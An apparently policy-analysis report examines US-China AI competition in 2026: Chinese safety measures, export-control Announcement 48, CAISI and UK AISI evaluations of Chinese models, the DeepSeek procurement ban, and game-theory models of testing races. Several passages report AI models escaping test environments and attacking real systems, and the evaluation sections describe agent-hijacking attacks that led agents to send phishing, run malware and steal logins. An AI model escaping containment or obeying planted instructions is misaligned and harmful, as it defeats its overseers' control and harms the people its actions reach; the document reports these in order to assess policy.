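Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that by mid-November, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive hacking skills and better defensive ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers can do this by leaving material on cyber attacks out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, calls that a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". The method suits open-weight models in particular, because a user with the weights can often remove a trained refusal but would have to teach the model a missing skill.

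Alibaba also withheld the weights of the latest version of its flagship Qwen model. It had kept some models closed before, but Qwen is one of the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3 in August, carrying out security reviews and telling organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. By contrast, under the American order, trusted partners get early access to the model itself.

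These changes are evidence against the premise that China will not accept burdens on its own developers. Three leading companies gave up some capability, and Alibaba gave up some of the openness that had won it foreign users. The burden may not equal the American one, and it applies to what companies release.

Outsiders can see little of the testing behind such changes. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to the specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine models had such a result at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

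The count covers only published results, and companies may have run tests that they kept private. It also combines minor models from 2021 with flagship models from 2026, so it doesn't show whether companies have become more open. It excludes the models released in November. Even so, an American official looking for a particular Chinese model's safety test results would usually have found none published.

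### How Beijing retaliates when it says so

China openly retaliated against American measures twice in the summer of 2026, and its other responses can be compared with those cases. In June it put ten American entities on an export restriction list and acted against 46 American companies in government procurement. One reason MOFCOM (2026) gave was the American listing of Chinese firms as military companies, which it called an "egregious practice".

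On 5 August the ministry announced five countermeasures to American bans on foreign-made drones, routers and other equipment, and to a ban on imports from 43 Chinese companies over forced labour in Xinjiang. China put seven American companies on a sanctions list, tightened export controls on drone-related goods and opened its first national security investigation under its foreign trade law. It said it had no choice but to respond, according to *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a summary by CISTEC, a Japanese trade-security body.

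In both cases Beijing penalized American companies and said it was responding to American blacklists and import bans. The ministry gave no such explanation for Announcement 48 and said instead that the draft was not directed at any country. This counts against the idea that China has been punishing the United States for testing AI models, because the ministry had openly announced its retaliation twice in one summer. Beijing may still have hidden its motive to protect the calmer relations that followed Xi's September meeting with Trump.

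### The Framework's September schedule

Framework 3.0 appeared on Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay. The timing seems less significant given that all three editions of the framework came out on a Monday during China's annual Cybersecurity Week. The standards committee released the first in Guangzhou on 9 September 2024 (Xinhua, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI*, 2024), and the second came out on 15 September 2025 (Lin, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, 2025).

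Xinhua's *China to unveil new version of AI safety governance framework* (2025) shows that officials announced the second edition a week before its release. The third edition involved 26 research institutes, universities and companies, so it is very unlikely to have been written over a weekend. There is almost no evidence that it was a reply to Amodei.

On 15 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, cited the new edition in reply to reporters' questions about warnings from the American AI industry, PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports. The document had been published the day before, so a diplomat who needed an answer would naturally cite it, whatever its drafters had in mind.

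The schedule explains when the Framework's new edition was published, but not its contents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. American accidents may well have shaped the new edition, but that would not make it a response to American government review. The Framework also lists supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk in its own right, which is a complaint about chip policy.

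Three other measures offer only weak evidence of a response to American oversight. The agent rules came out in May, before Trump's order, and concern how systems behave in use. The call for partners on the Chinese benchmark came six weeks after the order, so the timing fits better, but the benchmark has little in common with the American one, which is classified and measures hacking. The Chinese benchmark is open to companies that want to help design it, and content safety is first on its list. Chen places it alongside tighter oversight in the United States and Europe, so some general influence is possible. In the planning agency's November statements, its official spoke of a broad consensus on AI's opportunities and risks and did not cite any American rule.

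### Mythos and the July meetings

The meetings reported in July are a better candidate for a response to American moves. They took place in the weeks around Trump's order and the American suspension of foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Chinese officials were discussing a similar restriction on foreigners' access to Chinese models. Two of the Reuters sources also described a motive, saying that the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China.

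Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, had already said publicly that China needed its own Mythos. Such talk fits the retaliation account's prediction of more work on hacking skills. But the fear was of the model and how it might be used, not of the NSA's review.

Part of the idea, keeping some models at home, also predated Washington's use of its export powers on Anthropic. In May Chinese legal experts held a roundtable on open-source AI, and a journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The experts proposed three tiers: a simple filing for basic tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or a limit to domestic use for the most sensitive frontier models. They may have had in mind Anthropic's decision in April to limit access to Mythos, but that was a company's choice rather than a government measure.

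Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Beijing has reached the position Washington was in a few months earlier. He said some models "will eventually become dangerous" and China will have to face that. In his view, the United States met the problem first because its models were ahead. The evidence that China was responding to American capabilities is fairly strong here because it includes testimony about motive, but the evidence that it was responding to American testing is weak. The June suspension may have encouraged the talks by showing how quickly export law could restrict a model, but Reuters' sources did not draw that link.

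### Announcement 48 as mirroring

The best evidence of mirroring is Announcement 48's computing threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 order. Washington used it again in a January 2025 export rule covering model weights, which the Trump administration rescinded that May. China's commerce ministry has said it consulted international practice when drafting the list. ChinaTalk traces the figure to these American rules and notes that California's AI safety law uses it too.

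The borrowed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations has little effect at present, because no released Chinese model is thought to have passed it. The largest Chinese training runs reached about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the threshold. Whether a model needs a licence will depend on the conditions on parameters and rankings, which look like China's own design. Chinese companies are short of chips, so they often build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time. These models have many parameters but take relatively little computation to train, so a parameter count is more useful to a Chinese regulator than to an American one.

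China is also mirroring American export controls here rather than American reviews, since Announcement 48 does not require testing a model's capabilities before release. The announcement copies its threshold from two American rules that no longer exist, which suggests that China is not simply matching Washington's restrictions.

The ministry calls the revision routine. China has kept the catalogue since 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*. This history partly supports the ministry, but the 2026 draft is much larger than the last revision. It adds 40 technologies, while the 2025 revision added one, for making battery materials, and removed three. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the draft was "more than routine maintenance".

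China has used the catalogue to respond to Washington before. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold. The new draft similarly reflects the Manus case. Meta agreed to buy the start-up in December 2025, after Manus had moved to Singapore, and Beijing had to use its investment review powers to reverse the deal. Under the draft, a sale like that would need an export licence. In both cases, officials worried about an American buyer taking Chinese technology.

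Commercial motives explain more of the draft than American reviews do. The same announcement covers ultra-thin solar wafers and gene therapy platforms, which have nothing to do with American tests of hacking ability. Etzcorn observes that China has a growing edge in AI, solar power and biotechnology. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* say that the country once mainly imported technology, now exports it as well, and needs to keep core technologies from flowing out.

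However, commerce and security are hard to separate in Chinese policy. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, Xi said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry said it was concerned about malicious code in the hands of "non-state actors or malicious entities". That reason fits the ban on attack tools but does not explain the solar wafers.

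The draft would be of limited use in the distillation dispute, because foreigners could still get a model's answers through an app or a programming interface. It also would not hurt American start-ups much if the final text keeps the promised automatic licences for open models. The evidence that Announcement 48 borrows from American export controls is fairly strong, but the evidence that it responds to American pre-release testing is weak.

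### Incidents, commercial gain and the summits

Security incidents involving Chinese companies' own models are a plausible cause of the changes to those models. Moonshot's K3 got out of a British test environment in August, and the company then reduced the offensive capabilities of K3's successor. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Both incidents gave developers a reason to act by November, but neither can have prompted the June and July meetings, which came earlier.

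The draft export ban gave companies that want to publish their models' weights worldwide another reason to remove skills that might put a model on the prohibited list. Ding and Anderson connect the changes with the October proposal. The timing fits for Tencent's Hy4 but not for Z.ai, which held its security reviews in August. The evidence that companies responded to Chinese oversight is therefore moderate. Any influence from American oversight was indirect, through whatever it contributed to the Chinese draft.

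It is less clear why Alibaba withheld the Qwen weights. The draft doesn't control online access, so selling access to a closed model avoids the licensing question. It also brings in more money than giving the weights away. Chinese companies had accepted lower revenue to gain users and trust abroad, but a company with a strong enough model might stop doing so without regulatory pressure. Nobody outside Alibaba can say how much each reason mattered.

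Some of the timing is also consistent with China preparing to bargain. Announcement 48 came about three weeks after Xi's visit to the United States and a month before Trump spoke in Shenzhen. The comment period closed four days before that speech, and separate controls on drone parts and tunnel-boring machines took effect the day before it. A draft is useful in negotiations because the government can soften it without appearing to retreat. But a month is a normal length for a public consultation, and the July meetings suggest that work on the AI controls had begun well before either summit. The evidence for bargaining would be stronger if China published a final catalogue with fewer AI restrictions alongside an American concession on chips or sanctions.

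## What happens when states test each other's models

The US government tests Chinese AI models as well as American ones, and it publishes the results for the Chinese ones. It began doing so in September 2025, before Mythos and Trump's order, so Beijing has had longer to react to these tests than to the American review of American models. If an evaluation race is under way, there should be signs of it in this public testing of a rival's models.

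In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, compare American with "adversary" systems, and look for security flaws and foreign influence, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI was not responding to a Chinese test of an American model. NIST also calls the centre key to its work to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI can do both jobs and still measure honestly, but Chinese readers have good reason to check its methods.

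### CAISI's findings

The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

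DeepSeek did much worse on security. In an agent hijacking attack, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

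In December 2025 CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It judged the model the most capable yet from a Chinese developer but only a modest improvement on V3.1. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, K2 Thinking scored 40.0, the same as V3.1 and far below GPT-5's 73.5. The gap was smaller in mathematics, where K2 Thinking scored 93.1 to GPT-5's 91.8 on one set of competition problems and 84.3 to 91.9 on another.

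K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7 per cent when they were in English. An American who tested the model only in English would therefore have missed most of the censorship.

The next evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, covered only capability and cost. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models about two months old, but CAISI found a gap of eight months. V4 did cost less to run than the American model GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. In 2025, by contrast, CAISI had announced that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

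In July, CAISI called the safety results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "mixed". None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against the model. It held out longer against automated attacks than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a jailbreak, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

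The published results cover different ground each time:

| Chinese model | Published | Capability | Cost | Hijacking or misuse | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
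| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Hacking only | No | Partly | No |

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report and its published summaries on K2 Thinking and V4 make no recommendation about who should use the models. That advice came from a politician, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said when the DeepSeek results came out that they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

### The joint test of Kimi K3

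UK AISI joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3, and they published the results on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the two bodies could run only some of their hacking tests.

One test simulates an attack on a company network, with 32 steps and about 20 machines, that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models finished it in six and seven. The simulated network has no defenders and does not penalise an attacker for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone gave it initial access.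 Breaking into a well-run bank would be much harder.

K3 also got past the limits of a British test environment in August.

Because Britain took part, a second government supports the K3 findings. Beijing may not give British support much weight, since Britain is a close American ally and the two bodies ran the tests together.

### Chinese assessments of American models

Chinese companies routinely compare their models with American ones. DeepSeek's technical report compared V4 with leading American models on benchmarks DeepSeek chose, and Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, an older model, on a programming test that Z.ai could not have trained for. Z.ai published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or resistance to misuse, so its comparisons would interest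 buyers more than security agencies.

Chinese officials have made claims about American models and companies without publishing test results that outsiders could check. In an essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new level of cyber threat. The commerce ministry issued a statement accusing American companies of distilling Chinese models. Either claim may rest on unpublished tests. If a Chinese state laboratory published jailbreak or hijacking scores for an American model, that would be better evidence of an evaluation race, especially if the scores appeared soon after a CAISI report and came from similar tests.

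### Are the tests fair?

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that its tests are meant to scare customers away from cheaper Chinese models. A tester who wanted that outcome could get it by choosing comparison models, settings or tasks that favor American models.

The choice of comparison model matters most when comparing cost. The 2025 announcement relied on "one" American reference model, and it is not very hard to find a single American model that is cheaper. In 2026 CAISI published a rule for its choice, which excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained. CAISI published the result even though it favoured DeepSeek, whereas a body that only wanted to damage DeepSeek could have left out the cost comparison.

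The settings favour American models in one respect. For the capability tests on GLM-5.2, CAISI used versions of the American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, so the American scores describe models that the public cannot buy. That is sensible for estimating how dangerous a model could be, but it makes the scores less useful to customers. For the safety tests, CAISI switched those safeguards back on and compared the American services with a self-hosted copy of GLM-5.2 that had no extra filter. CAISI warned that results could differ on Z.ai's own online service, which might do better. The conclusion that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards is therefore fair for the downloaded model but less certain for Z.ai's service.

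In other respects CAISI took care to test the Chinese models fairly. It used the settings their developers recommended and reproduced some of the developers' own scores to rule out errors in its setup. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests it used a prompt written by Z.ai; without it, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

Results on unpublished tasks are harder to judge. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, V4 scored 74 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, which CAISI has not published and nobody in Beijing can inspect, the scores were 44 and 78. The gap is more likely to be wider on PortBench because developers can train on public tasks, deliberately or by accident, but not on secret ones, than because CAISI built a test that Chinese models fail. V4 also fell well behind, with 46 per cent against 79, on a restricted set of reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize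 Foundation, which is not part of the government. CAISI also says it chose its benchmarks before it saw any results.

The result also depends on how CAISI combines the scores. It gives equal weight to five fields, and the nine benchmarks it reported for V4 included three tests of mathematics and one of abstract reasoning. V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent on each mathematics test and tied with GPT-5.5 on one of them. Weighting every benchmark equally would also be defensible. It would have given mathematics three times the weight of abstract reasoning, and V4 would probably have looked closer to the frontier.

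The test of party narratives is the most political part. It measures agreement with one government's talking points, so it cannot show whether American models lean towards Washington's. The difference between K2 Thinking's Chinese and English answers suggests that the test does measure something real, and it matters to anyone who gets news from a chatbot. CAISI did not include this kind of test in its 2026 reports on V4 and GLM-5.2.

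Independent estimates mostly agree with CAISI on capability. UK AISI's work on hacking and Epoch AI's general index both put Chinese or open-weight models several months behind, as CAISI does. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* reports that a preliminary, unofficial Epoch score for K3 lay exactly on the Chinese trend line, which fits the testers' view that K3 improved on GLM-5.2 but was still behind the American frontier. These checks do not cover the 2025 figures on hijacking and jailbreaks.

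On this evidence, the measurements are reasonably sound, and the political slant was mostly in how officials presented them in 2025. Later results may deserve less trust, because by November 2026 CAISI's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. A foreign government would be right to ask whether CAISI would still publish a result like the one on V4's cost.

### The order against DeepSeek

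On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order that bars civilian federal agencies from buying DeepSeek products and requires them to remove any they have. The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, although Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) called it a ban on AI from "Chinese companies". The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) explains. Agencies can ask for exceptions.

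The DHS order to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies was months old by then. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July, while CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June. The Commerce Department, the US Navy and several states had already restricted DeepSeek. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders without giving reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

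DHS's main reason for the civilian order was concern about data. DeepSeek stores user data on servers in China, where the government can demand access, so prompts typed by federal employees could give Chinese intelligence useful information. DHS also cited research that had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Neither reason has much to do with what CAISI measured. CyberScoop notes that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

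The argument about servers is strong against DeepSeek's own app but weak against a copy of the model that an American contractor downloads and runs on American machines, because those prompts don't have to reach China. For such products, the hijacking results would have been a better reason, since a hijacked agent inside a government network is dangerous wherever its server is. DHS did say that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities and produce biased or harmful content.

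The order also doesn't follow CAISI's ranking of Chinese models. GLM-5.2 outscored DeepSeek V4 Pro at hacking, and K3 outscored GLM-5.2, yet the order covers neither GLM-5.2 nor K3. The September advisory on distillation named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). DeepSeek was the best known of the six and the one agencies had already restricted, which probably explains its selection better than any test score does.

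China's commerce ministry responded on 20 October by accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies. It told Washington to revoke the restrictions and warned that China would take "all necessary measures". Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning made a similar complaint, according to KSAT's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). The commerce ministry also objected that day to American sanctions on five Chinese entities over alleged theft of AI trade secrets.

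The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry also argued that the ban disregarded what Trump and Xi had agreed, and urged Washington to use the two countries' new AI dialogue. Mullin had signed the order before the leaders met in September, so the complaint is stronger against its publication than against the order itself. But the leaders had also met in Beijing in May, and the ministry may have been referring to that meeting.

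In August the ministry had answered American import bans with five specific countermeasures, but in October it issued only a threat and an invitation to talk. The ban probably did DeepSeek little harm, since its models are mostly free and American agencies were unlikely to be important customers. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, expected it to hurt American agencies and contractors most, because they had to switch to more expensive tools. Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* also quotes his view that Washington cannot contain a model that anyone can download. Beijing was due to host Trump in Shenzhen a month later, which gave it another reason for restraint.

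### Why open weights make the contest unequal

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission because it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on rented servers. Z.ai could not see the questions, limit the number of attempts or withdraw the model. CAISI could do the same with most leading Chinese models, because most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, calls this an "all in" strategy and counts over 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family.

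A Chinese state laboratory that wanted to test American models in turn could download OpenAI's gpt-oss, but that would reveal little about the most capable ones. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss scored 49.5 on Cybench, while GPT-5 scored 73.5. To test a leading closed model, the laboratory would have to use it as a customer, with every safeguard switched on. The developer could read each prompt and close the account. Anthropic had already put code into its programming tool to detect users in China, and in June the US government forced it to cut off all foreigners.

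| | American testers | Chinese testers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading closed American models | With the developer's help, sometimes before release and with safeguards reduced | As customers at best, with safeguards on |
| Open American models | Freely | Freely |
| Open Chinese models | Freely | Freely |
| Closed Chinese models | As customers at best | Through the regulator's powers to inspect |

Washington therefore knows much more about Chinese models than Beijing knows about American ones, which makes the security dilemma worse on the Chinese side. American officials can check most of their fears about a Chinese model by downloading it. A Chinese official who sees only the public version of Mythos's successor has to guess what it can do without its safeguards, and a cautious one will tend to guess high.

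Openness also benefits the Chinese companies, because CAISI's reports amount to a free security audit. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than earlier Chinese models, but there is no evidence that Z.ai learned from the DeepSeek results.

The imbalance may shrink in a way that leaves both sides knowing less. Alibaba has withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, and China's draft export rules would require a licence to send leading models abroad. The K3 test shows how such restrictions could limit CAISI's work. Moonshot had not yet published the model's weights, so the testers ran fewer tests and estimated K3's general hacking ability from a single benchmark, with a wider margin of error. If China's best models become closed, the United States will face some of the uncertainty that China faces now.

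### The incident channel and the dialogue

While this testing went on, the two governments began to discuss warning each other directly about dangers. At talks with Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system. The system would let each side flag incidents that threaten national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out chip controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid and constructive, and as part of consultations on trade.

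Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel when they met in Washington later that week. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". A month later, however, China's commerce ministry used "AI" in its name for the new talks, the "China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism".

On 10 November Bessent went further, telling an audience in New York that the two sides "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and would also discuss how to keep human judgement in command of AI. In the same speech, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that the two governments had agreed to establish the alert channel. The two presidents had made that agreement, whereas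 the exchange of testing practices was an expectation expressed by one country's treasury secretary.

The Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi on 19 November did not settle the matter. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. It reported that, by China's account, both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI and drug controls, and that Washington had not yet published its own account. Trump told reporters only that he and Xi had spoken about AI, trade and oil, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump repeated his opposition to global rules.

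| Step | Who has confirmed it | Status after Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for alerts about serious incidents | American officials, after the September summit | Agreed; Bessent still spoke in November of establishing it |
| Dialogue on AI | Both governments, under different names | Agreed |
| Exchange of practices for testing before release | Bessent | An expectation |
| Greater cooperation on AI | China's account of the Shenzhen meeting | A general pledge |

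Trump's opposition to global rules does not rule out the exchange, since two countries can compare methods without binding themselves to anything. The dispute over chips is a larger threat to it. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions days before the summit, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Bessent kept chips out of the September talks on alerts, but Beijing could still respond to the next round of controls by suspending the dialogue, which would do China little harm.

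An exchange of testing practices could begin with material that is already public. CAISI runs its agent tests on Inspect, UK AISI's public software, and publishes the limits it sets on each attempt and the formula it uses to turn scores into a ranking. China could publish the equivalent for its own new benchmark. Sharing the tasks in PortBench or the NSA's classified benchmark would be much harder, because the tasks reveal what the United States knows how to test, and a developer that obtained them could train its models to pass.

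The two countries' testers could still usefully compare how they contain a model during a hacking test and how they check that it is not deceiving them, without exchanging test tasks. The July attack on Hugging Face is a recent example of what can happen when containment is poor. The two governments would also have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report. Otherwise, each might withhold the cases the other most wants to hear about.

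Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A joint text mentioning the testing of models before release, or a first meeting between the two countries' testers, would show that Beijing shares Bessent's expectation.

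## What formal models of technology races predict

Whether China responds to an American review by racing or by testing depends partly on what it stands to gain from each. Game theorists represent such choices in a formal model, which sets out what each side can do and what each outcome is worth to it. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. The results depend on the values the theorist assumes, and nobody outside Beijing knows what values China's leaders would use. But theorists can use the models to find which values lead to a race.

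### Testing as a two-by-two game

In a hypothetical race, two states have equally good AI models. Each either tests its model before release or skips the test to save time. A state that skips the test finishes ahead of one that doesn't. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. The state that finishes first gets 10 points, and the other gets none. A tested model is safe, but an untested model that finishes first has a one-in-five chance of causing an accident that harms both states equally.

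The table gives one state's average payoff if an accident costs each state 10 points, and if it costs each of them 60.

| What the two states do | Accident costs 10 | Accident costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 5 | 5 |
| This state skips, its rival tests | 8 | −2 |
| This state tests, its rival skips | −2 | −12 |
| Both skip | 3 | −7 |

With the less severe accident, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that skips testing gets 8 points instead of 5 if its rival tests, and 3 instead of −2 if its rival skips. Both states therefore skip and get 3 points each, although they would have got 5 each if both had tested.

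With the more harmful accident, the game is an assurance game. A state does better by testing if its rival tests (5 against −2) and by skipping if its rival skips (−7 against −12). Both testing and both skipping are therefore equilibria, and each state tests if it expects the other to. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that a race to superintelligence would be one because it would be so dangerous. In this example, the game changes when the loss from an accident reaches 25 points, because a one-in-five chance of that loss cancels the 5 points that a state otherwise gains by skipping while its rival tests.

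The harm from a rival's accident also determines whether a state can protect itself by testing when its rival does not. If the 60-point accident hurt only the state that caused it, a state that tested while its rival skipped testing would get 0 points, compared with −1 if it skipped too, so it would test whatever its rival did. When the accident harms both states, the one that tested loses the race and is still harmed by the accident.

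American testing gives China no reason to skip testing in either version. In the prisoner's dilemma, China skips testing regardless of what the United States does, and in the assurance game, China has a reason to test if it can observe American testing.

A careful state might still win by luck. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, allow for this. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give three ranges:

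- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times what a safe win is worth, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game.
- Above that, each pauses whatever the other does.

The formulas also allow for a leader and a laggard. If the leader would win 88 per cent of races in which both made the same choice, there is a range from about 1.4 to 3.6 times the value of a safe win in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. This is close to what American critics of safety rules fear, but in that range the laggard would race even if the leader raced too, so the leader's restraint doesn't cause the laggard to race.

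*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion. It assumes that the winner gets a large prize and anyone later gets little. Under that assumption, a larger shared catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rivals deploy a technology at an expected loss. The two-by-two game suggests why this can happen. If the rival is going to skip review, the state faces the same chance of an accident whatever it does, so only the prize affects its decision. Fear of disaster therefore restrains a state mainly when it thinks its rival might hold back too.

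### *Racing to the Precipice*

In practice a developer chooses how careful to be, as well as whether to test at all. The best-known model of that choice comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Teams compete to build the first very powerful AI under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
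- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' AI has no effect.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e* is enmity. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

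Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as (1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. Otherwise it chooses Δ/*e*, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*.

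For example, if the two capabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the enmity is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If the leader chose 0.5, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.3 to the laggard, while losing would be worth only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. When the leader chooses 0.25, undercutting and losing are both worth 0.05 to the laggard, so it gains nothing by undercutting. Halving the enmity or doubling the capability gap would raise the leader's safety level to 0.5.

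In this equilibrium the laggard's safety level is 0.05. The leader's is 0.2 higher, a difference equal to its lead. Amodei likewise says democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows.

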